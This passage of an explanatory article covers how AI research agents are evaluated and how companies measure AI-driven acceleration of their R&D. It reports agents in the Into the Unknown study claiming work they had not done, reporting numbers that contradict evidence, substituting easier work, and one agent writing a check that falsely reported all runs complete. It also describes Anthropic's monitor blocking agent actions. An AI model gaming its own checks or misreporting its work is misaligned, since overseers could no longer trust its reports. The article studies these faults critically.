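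Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers, better scaffolds and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher in the first study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. According to MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the project behind the study aims to publish an open-world evaluation every month or two. It doesn't appear to have released any more shadow evaluations yet.

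Newer models could change the result. Opus 5.5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*. But those tasks had a score to improve, so they don't show whether Opus 5.5 would abandon a failing project.

A much larger study from November 2026 found a similar weakness in originality. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories each led a study, mostly on small language models, while people chose only the broad topics and provided the hardware and budgets (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or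 problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

Reviewers who saw only the text also found that the agents in that study tended to overstate negative findings, which was Nguyen's main complaint about the tabular paper. The study's high marks for clarity are harder to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, in which both experts found the writing nearly impenetrable. One possible reason is that language models supplied ratings in the larger study, and they may parse dense prose better than people do. The agents there also chose their own hypotheses and often settled on small variations of existing benchmarks, whereas Africa and Nguyen's questions left agents less room to pick something easy.

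## Can a checklist grade a whole research project?

In the shadow evaluations, experts decided what was wrong with the agents' papers after reading them. An expert can also list beforehand the conditions any good answer must meet, without saying how to meet them. The agent still gets a whole unsolved problem, but testers can grade its work item by item, as PaperBench does with rubrics based on finished papers.

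These are necessary conditions, so they are better for rejecting papers than for approving them. In the web-page project, the team could require that both models train on the same amount of text, that they differ by more than two runs of the same model do, and that every number in the paper matches a log. A paper that fails any of these checks isn't reliable, but it could pass all three and still be of no interest to anyone.

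The main test of this kind is *Into the Unknown*, from October 2026. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met every condition.

### Fifteen problems nobody has solved

Lee and colleagues worked with ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. The scientists chose papers of their own and proposed a follow-up to each. As far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and they thought each would be worth publishing if done well.

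Most of the 15 problems come from the natural sciences, such as plasma physics, quantum computing and computational chemistry. Three are in machine learning for science, and none is about building better language models. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about whether agents can do AI research, although all 15 problems, like AI research, need only code and computing power. About half are exploratory, which means the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. One example is finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate.

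One problem concerns SNAP, a method for calculating the energy of a metal from a hand-designed description of each atom's surroundings. The agent must replace that description with one learned from data, but it can choose what kind. When trained on all the data, the new version must be at least as accurate as the old one for tantalum. The agent must also measure accuracy when training on 5% of the data, 10%, and so on up to 95%, using ten random samples at each size, and try the method on at least one other metal.

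Claude Opus 5 drafted the conditions from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Some of these edits allowed other methods. For example, one draft item for the SNAP problem required a particular software setting. The scientist replaced it with the physical property that the setting guarantees, that an isolated atom has zero energy. An agent that ensured this in another way might have failed the original item.

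Each problem has three sets of conditions. The integrity conditions concern whether the work is trustworthy, for example whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. The completeness conditions cover what the agent has to hand in, and the sufficiency conditions are the scientist's requirements for a successful follow-up. If $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares of items that a paper passes in the three sets, it counts as valid only if

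$$p_1 = p_2 = p_3 = 1.$$

Good work on one item can't make up for failure on another, as it can in PaperBench's weighted average.

The agents could read all the conditions before they started, whereas PaperBench hides its rubric. They had internet access, no time limit, and, for six of the problems, eight H200 GPUs. When an agent stopped, the testers restarted it, up to five times, until it judged its work complete.

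### High item scores, but no valid paper

GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 97.77% of the integrity items and 83.62% of the direction-specific items, which cover completeness and sufficiency. However, none of its 15 papers met every condition. The table shows five of the nine agents.

| | Integrity items passed | Direction-specific items passed | Papers meeting all integrity conditions | Papers meeting all completeness conditions | Papers meeting all sufficiency conditions |
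|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.77% | 83.62% | 11 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.38% | 80.00% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.73% | 74.89% | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.50% | 71.00% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.41% | 44.25% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Across all nine agents, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have done work it hadn't. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

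Lee and colleagues describe all 114 failing papers as not honest. That is too strong for some, because a careless mismatch is enough to fail. But few failed only because the grading was strict, since 104 would still fail if 90% of the integrity items were enough to pass. The failures also depend heavily on the agent. Even at 90%, six of the nine agents had no passing papers, while Astra had 13.

Fable 5's results show why integrity needs its own score. It passed nearly as many direction-specific items as GPT-5.6 Sol (71% against 75%) but far fewer integrity items (67% against 89%). Someone who graded only the direction-specific items would have judged the two agents about equally useful.

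### What does zero out of 15 mean?

Astra's zero successes in 15 papers are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 18%, by the same calculation as for the two shadow evaluations. Pooling all 135 papers would lower that limit to about 2%, but most of those papers came from weaker agents, so the 2% limit wouldn't apply to Astra.

The conditions also differ in importance. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation runs or a log of each training run. A dated plan lets readers check that the agent didn't choose its analysis after seeing the results. But a missing log doesn't make a finding false, and a colleague could ask for it. Missing files can't explain the whole result, though, because the scientists' success conditions are a separate set and no paper met all of those either.

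The success conditions are strict, since an item passes only if the AI judge gives it the highest rating. In the SNAP problem, the minimum is to try the method on one other metal, but the task also describes a more ambitious level, at which the method needs at most half the usual data on all three of the other metals provided. A paper that reaches only the minimum may therefore still fail some items. Overall, 83 papers missed the scientific targets, and the other 52 failed on something else, such as the required procedure or the analysis.

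With a pass mark of 90%, four of Astra's 15 papers (26.67%) meet the scientists' success conditions. That is probably a better guide to how close Astra came than the zero. However, the rule applies to each set of conditions separately, and the published figures don't show how many of the four would also pass the other two sets. The 90% rule also doesn't depend on which items are missing, so a paper could pass without a fair comparison, which may be the condition that matters most.

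The zero is hard to interpret mainly because nobody has carried out these projects, so nobody knows whether the conditions can be met. For example, there may be no learned description of atoms that matches SNAP with half the data, in which case a careful human team would fail too. Giving a few of the problems to people would show how much of the result is due to the agents.

### Stopping before the goal

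The logs contain better evidence of the agents' weaknesses. Lee and colleagues read the logs behind 64 papers. They drew these from a pool of 105 rather than all 135, so the shares may not hold for the full set. In 58 of the 64, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed it hadn't met a requirement but accepted this instead of trying another approach. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

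For example, Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes each, but its launch program included only one size. Fable 5 then wrote a checking program that took its list of runs from the launch program rather than the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started. Fable 5 relied on this result in later reviews.

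GPT-5.6 Sol worked on a learned description of atoms and made substantial attempts to improve it. It eventually acknowledged that the method missed the data target and did worse than the baseline on all three extra metals. It then wrote the paper anyway and checked only that its records were complete. The paper honestly reported the shortfall, but the agent had no deadline and could have tried a different method. The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved in much the same way without a list of conditions, so knowing exactly what the expert wanted didn't solve the problem.

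Running for longer doesn't seem to help either. When Lee and colleagues compared attempts by the same agent on different problems, longer runs didn't pass a larger share of items. GPT-5.6 Sol was the fastest of the agents they discuss, with a median run of 2.9 hours, and was still one of the best. These comparisons can't show what would happen if an agent spent extra time on a new approach, because the agents decided when to stop.

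### Did the judge get it right?

GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four verdicts were passes. To check the grading, the scientists read anonymous papers on their own topics by Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's verdicts matched all 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a paper had achieved its goal.

This is good evidence that the rejected papers by those three agents had failed. But the check didn't include any of Astra's papers, which came closest to passing. It also started mostly from faults that the scientists had found, so it is weaker evidence of how often the judge fails good work. Even rare mistakes of that kind matter when a paper must pass every item. If a rubric had 50 items and the judge had a 2% chance of wrongly failing each one, a flawless paper would pass only about 36% of the time.

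### Making only some conditions compulsory

A less severe design applies the all-or-nothing rule only to the most important conditions. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) does this in 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own past research. An agent gets a short brief, like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, and has ten hours to produce numerical results and a paper. A program compares the numbers with reference values, and GPT-5.6 Sol grades the work using a rubric written by the physicist who did the original project.

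The rubric has blocking criteria, which any valid study must meet, and quality criteria, which earn 0, 1 or 2 points. If the numbers are wrong or the agent fails a blocking criterion, the whole attempt scores zero. Otherwise the score is

$$S = 100\times\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the number of points for quality criterion $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. In one task, the agent has to find the point at which a chain of atoms changes from a disordered state to an ordered one. Understanding what type of transition this is counts as a blocking criterion, while finding and using three relevant sources only affects the quality score.

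Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 27.4% (46 of 168 attempts). It got the numbers right in 77 attempts but failed a blocking criterion in 31 of those, which a test that checked only the numbers would have passed. In another task, agents mostly got the right numbers from an argument that worked only in a special case. The brief had asked for a general argument, so failing them is fair.

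As in *Into the Unknown*, average scores overstate performance. In the first round, Astra averaged 83.4% on the quality criteria but passed only 25 of 168 attempts. Here, however, the pass rule is lenient enough to separate good agents from weak ones.

The physicists also read the logs and output of all 168 of these attempts and found that nine had been wrongly marked as failures. In one case, text-recognition software had dropped the minus sign from a correct number in the agent's paper. In another, the task had asked for a calculation too large to run. Correcting the nine errors raises the number of passes from 25 to 34, so the original grading had missed about a quarter of the real successes. You et al. fixed the faulty tasks and repeated or regraded the affected attempts. Finding such errors took a lot of the expert time that a checklist is meant to save.

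Human-written papers don't always pass either. For 33 tasks, the physicists supplied their own papers or manuscripts, and the AI judge graded them on the applicable criteria. At least one blocking criterion applied to 20 of these. They passed 55 of 58 such criteria, and three papers failed one each. The physicists hadn't written these papers for the test, and the judge may have made mistakes. Still, a human team might also miss a condition in *Into the Unknown*, where every item is compulsory.

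Astra's integrity score may be too high because Astra graded its own papers. In *FrontierPhysics*, Opus 5.5 judged its own attempts at the physics tasks and passed 44, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed 37 of the same attempts. Astra may not favour itself in this way, but a judge from another company would have been a useful check.

One clear advantage of the physics tasks is that somebody has already completed the project, so success is possible. The drawback is that they don't test agents on unsolved problems. An agent that disagrees with the reference values fails, even in the unlikely event that the physicist was wrong.

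### A similar result in computer science

The end-to-end tasks in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) are closer to AI research because they come from computer science. An agent starts from an idea and must plan and run the experiments, analyse the results, and submit a report and code. An AI judge grades the work against a rubric.

The best agents of 2025 completed up to about 70% of the steps on average, but they completed every step in at most 5% of experiments. The same gap between single steps and whole experiments appeared in EXP-Bench, so it isn't limited to the natural sciences. Both rates are out of date because companies have since replaced the models.

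### What a list written in advance leaves out

Lee and colleagues also asked the scientists what they would criticise as peer reviewers and how the agents' papers compared with their own in quality and impact. They then checked whether the rubrics covered each criticism and, if so, whether the AI judge agreed.

| | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
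| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The agreement on weaknesses is impressive because the scientists set the conditions before seeing any of the papers. But for quality and impact, the rubric and the judge together caught only about 35 of the 73 criticisms. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric had items about this, but the judge saw a detailed comparison with earlier methods and gave the paper high ratings.

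Testers can turn such criticisms into new items, as Lee and colleagues suggest. That should work for recurring faults, but it can't cover a good result that nobody expected. Suppose an agent in the web-page project finds that the filter makes no difference, but also that the team's test text appears in its training data. The second finding could undermine a year of the team's experiments and be worth far more than an answer about the filter, but a checklist about filtering would give it no credit.

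An agent might also have a good reason to change the goal. If it proved that no learned description could match SNAP with half the data, it would have an important result but still miss the target. Lee and colleagues accept that narrowing a project can be reasonable in research, but count it as a failure to carry out the direction the scientist set. That rule is sensible for testing whether agents can follow a plan, but less suitable for testing whether they can do research, which includes recognising bad plans. Future evaluations will need to be flexible enough to assess unexpected findings, according to You and colleagues.

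Testers could allow for surprises by using the checklist only to decide which papers an expert should read. In *Into the Unknown*, grading took about 28 minutes per paper, whereas the experts in the shadow evaluations needed days. If the testers had applied only the integrity conditions, the scientists would have had 21 papers to read instead of 135. Most of those conditions, such as whether the numbers match the logs, also apply to results that nobody predicted. The scientists could then judge whether an unexpected finding was worth having.

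## What do measurements inside AI companies add?

AI companies can watch agents work on real research alongside their staff, which outside testers rarely can. But they face much the same choice as benchmark designers. They can measure how much of the work AI does, which resembles grading by subtask, or how fast their models improve, which is closer to judging the outcome.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI R&D, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but neither estimate can be calculated from the other.

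### How much of the work does Claude lead?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL3, "collaborates", AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. To reach AL5, it would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy the solution.

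Anthropic reviewed Slack messages and other internal records to find out what work its staff and agents were doing. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

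The share of work an agent leads depends on how the company divides the work into tasks and weights them. Suppose the team with the web-page filter spends 20 hours on 40 small coding jobs and another 20 hours on a single task, deciding which rule to test. If an agent leads all the coding jobs, it leads 98% of the tasks but only half of the hours. If the choice of rule mostly determines whether the project succeeds, even half overstates the agent's contribution. Another company's 26% could therefore mean something quite different.

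The size of the rise also depends on where the boundary between levels falls. If much of Anthropic's work was near the top of AL3 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved a lot of it to AL4. The rise is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful.

Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were valuable, but they didn't put Anthropic four years ahead, because it would never have spent four years on them.

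### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The definition allows for a lot of human help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This figure counts a one-line correction the same as an afternoon spent fixing the agent's work, so it doesn't measure how much time the agents saved. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. But Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude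 needed no corrections, so the two companies' success rates aren't comparable. At both companies, an AI system judged whether the agent had succeeded.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full day to the total.

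OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research that Epoch AI had defined: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in every phase between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the output. This is weak evidence about how much agents influence planning, because OpenAI measured the shares in tokens (fragments of text), and a plan that changes the whole project may take one paragraph while the code for it takes thousands of lines.

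The evidence on debugging is more convincing because it comes from what researchers chose to do. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers apparently now ask an agent first. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents fixed almost every technical fault by themselves but made poor decisions about the research.

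### From faster tasks to faster research

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster, connects the amount of work that AI does with the pace of the whole. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents make 80 of those days' work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it would be only five times faster. Anthropic says it has run into a textbook case of this limit, known as Amdahl's law, with human code review as the slow part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own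 code*.

To apply the law to the R&D Automation Index, we assume for illustration that its percentages are shares of the time the work took before AI. Claude would then lead the work that took 26% of that time, collaborate on the work that took 64%, and contribute little to the other 10%. We also assume that the work Claude leads becomes ten times faster.

| Speed-up where Claude collaborates | Speed-up of the whole |
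|---|---|
| None | 1.3 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 times | 3.5 times |

The answer depends mostly on the work that Claude doesn't lead, about which the headline figure of 26% tells us nothing.

The law also assumes that every project needs the same amount of each kind of work as before. In practice, researchers can change the mix. When code takes almost no effort to write, the web-page team could write 20 small experiments to rule out bad filtering rules before it trains one large model. This would save time on the part that agents can't speed up.

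Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, relax this assumption by describing each input with an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Suppose the elasticity of research output is always 0.8 for the work agents speed up and 0.2 for the rest. Making the first kind ten times more productive then raises output by

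$$10^{0.8}\approx 6.3,$$

compared with 3.6 under fixed proportions, and there is no longer a ceiling of five. That is probably too optimistic for very large speed-ups, because researchers can't keep replacing large training runs with more code. Cunningham and colleagues therefore let the elasticities fall as something else becomes scarce, such as human judgement, data or computing power for experiments.

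OpenAI's safety restrictions in August, which limited where its Astra model could run, gave a small example of how research adapts. In the week after the restrictions, one group of training workloads used 59% less computing power for Astra-class models and 17% more for other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the drop, although nobody knows whether the researchers learned as much from the other work.

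### Has progress become twice as fast?

A company can measure how quickly its models improve instead of adding up tasks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", defined as a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that is attributable to AI. Measuring the pace of progress avoids having to decide which tasks count. It also allows for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research while people still do part of every project.

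In a public report in August, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled its pace. It was less certain in a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic again judged that the pace hadn't doubled. The card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it doesn't rule out a doubling.

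The newest figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). If scores had previously risen by 10 points a year, they would now be rising by 19.

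Including Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. Someone who could test only public models would have seen less acceleration.

However, the result has the same weakness as the fixed-metric tasks, because METR's conclusion concerns well-specified tasks. Measuring the pace of a whole company removes the need to list research tasks, but the measure still relies on a list of benchmarks. If Anthropic has become much better at training models for work with a clear score, its index will rise faster even if the models are no better at choosing a research question. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI R&D benchmarks, from the broader ones that most economically valuable work needs.

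### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, which is a weaker claim than saying AI doubled the pace. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 and AI accounts for just over half of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.45 times as fast. If AI accounts for nearly all of the increase, the factor is close to 1.9.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed", based on her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy. She may be right, but if AI has to account for the entire doubling, the published estimates don't show whether the threshold has been crossed. The acceleration also has to last, but METR's comparison covers only one year.

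Comparing Anthropic with an identical company whose staff had no AI tools would be the ideal way to isolate AI's contribution. Nobody can do this, so METR had to rule out other causes. It is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change, but companies also use a lot of computing power for experiments and hire more people. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, and the company points out that its computing power grew a lot over the same period.

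New techniques can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

There may not be one correct way to divide credit for faster research between AI and computing power. Suppose AI tools alone would make research 1.3 times faster and extra computing power alone 1.2 times faster, but together they make it 1.9 times faster because researchers can run many more agents. Multiplying the separate effects gives only 1.56. The rest comes from the combination, and a company could assign it to AI, to computing power or to both.

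Asking the staff doesn't solve this. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Between that poll and METR's assessment, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. By the time of the assessment, users of the most capable internal model were reporting an average gain of about 12 times in informal polls and interviews.

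A 12-fold gain for individuals and a 1.9-fold gain for the company can both be true. By Amdahl's law, the overall gain would be 1.9-fold if the 12-fold gain applied to about 52% of the work and the rest stayed the same. The comparison is rough, because the employees compared themselves with having no AI at all, while METR compared the past year with an earlier period when staff already used some AI. The employees may also have misjudged how long the work would have taken them without AI.

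### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

Doubling the pace once isn't the same as progress that keeps getting faster by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the latter self-sustaining acceleration, which means that the growth rate keeps rising even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. They let $A$ stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. $C$ stands for the capabilities of the models, and $\dot A$ for the rate at which $A$ improves. The condition is

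$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on further progress, and it shrinks as ideas get harder to find. The second is the effect of the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make more capable models, which then find better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.2. If the second term is 0.6, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. If better agents raise the second term to 0.9, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

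Chan, Winter and colleagues' equation for full automation is a special case of the newer model. In that case, the left side becomes $1-\beta+\lambda$, which exceeds 1 exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. The newer model also covers a company where people still do part of the work, as they do today.

Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how close the field is to self-sustaining acceleration. Each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI R&D by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported gains that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of about 2.4 and 15% to about 4. On this estimate, the acceleration wasn't self-sustaining in September 2026, but the gain per point had been rising.

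The authors call this a rough calculation, and the 9% depends on the same kind of self-reports that probably overstate the gains at Anthropic. *TasteVal* provides some evidence for a higher figure, because its trend in models' skill at choosing experiments since December 2025 works out at about 16% per point. But that is one skill on eight tasks, and a whole company's productivity could grow much more slowly.

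METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent progress from accelerating further. Readers can't assess this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### What else could companies report?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest several figures that companies could publish without revealing much. The most useful would be how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, how their R&D spending divides between people, data and computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The efficiency figure would distinguish better methods from bigger training runs. AI's share of advances would be hard to define, since most advances combine human and AI work, but it would measure research progress more directly than lines of code do.

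Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose tracking the share of R&D spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than staff. This share should rise if AI takes over research, though it could also rise because chips get more expensive. They also want companies to record how often AI systems try to subvert their work or oversight. Together with data on researchers' time, these figures could show whether people are keeping up with the agents they supervise, which an automation index can't show.

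Anthropic already publishes some figures on oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions before the agents could carry them out and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many violations, so the figure would be more informative if Anthropic also reported how many planted violations the monitor catches.

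### Who checks the companies?

The companies chose these measures, collected the data and decided what to publish. They may want to exaggerate AI's contribution to impress investors, or play it down because a high estimate can trigger stricter safeguards. At the time of METR's assessment, Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

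METR had already reviewed an earlier judgement by Anthropic, the section on automated R&D in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) argued that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that much of the case depended on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of the staff could disagree. METR also criticised the survey's wording, and its earlier research had shown how badly people estimate such things.

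For the November assessment, METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It takes no payment for this work, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about some of the results, and much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

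Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A second independent group with the same access could check the conclusions without publishing the secrets, and Anthropic has said it will admit evaluators from several organisations. METR assessed only Anthropic, so OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern still depends on OpenAI's own measurements.
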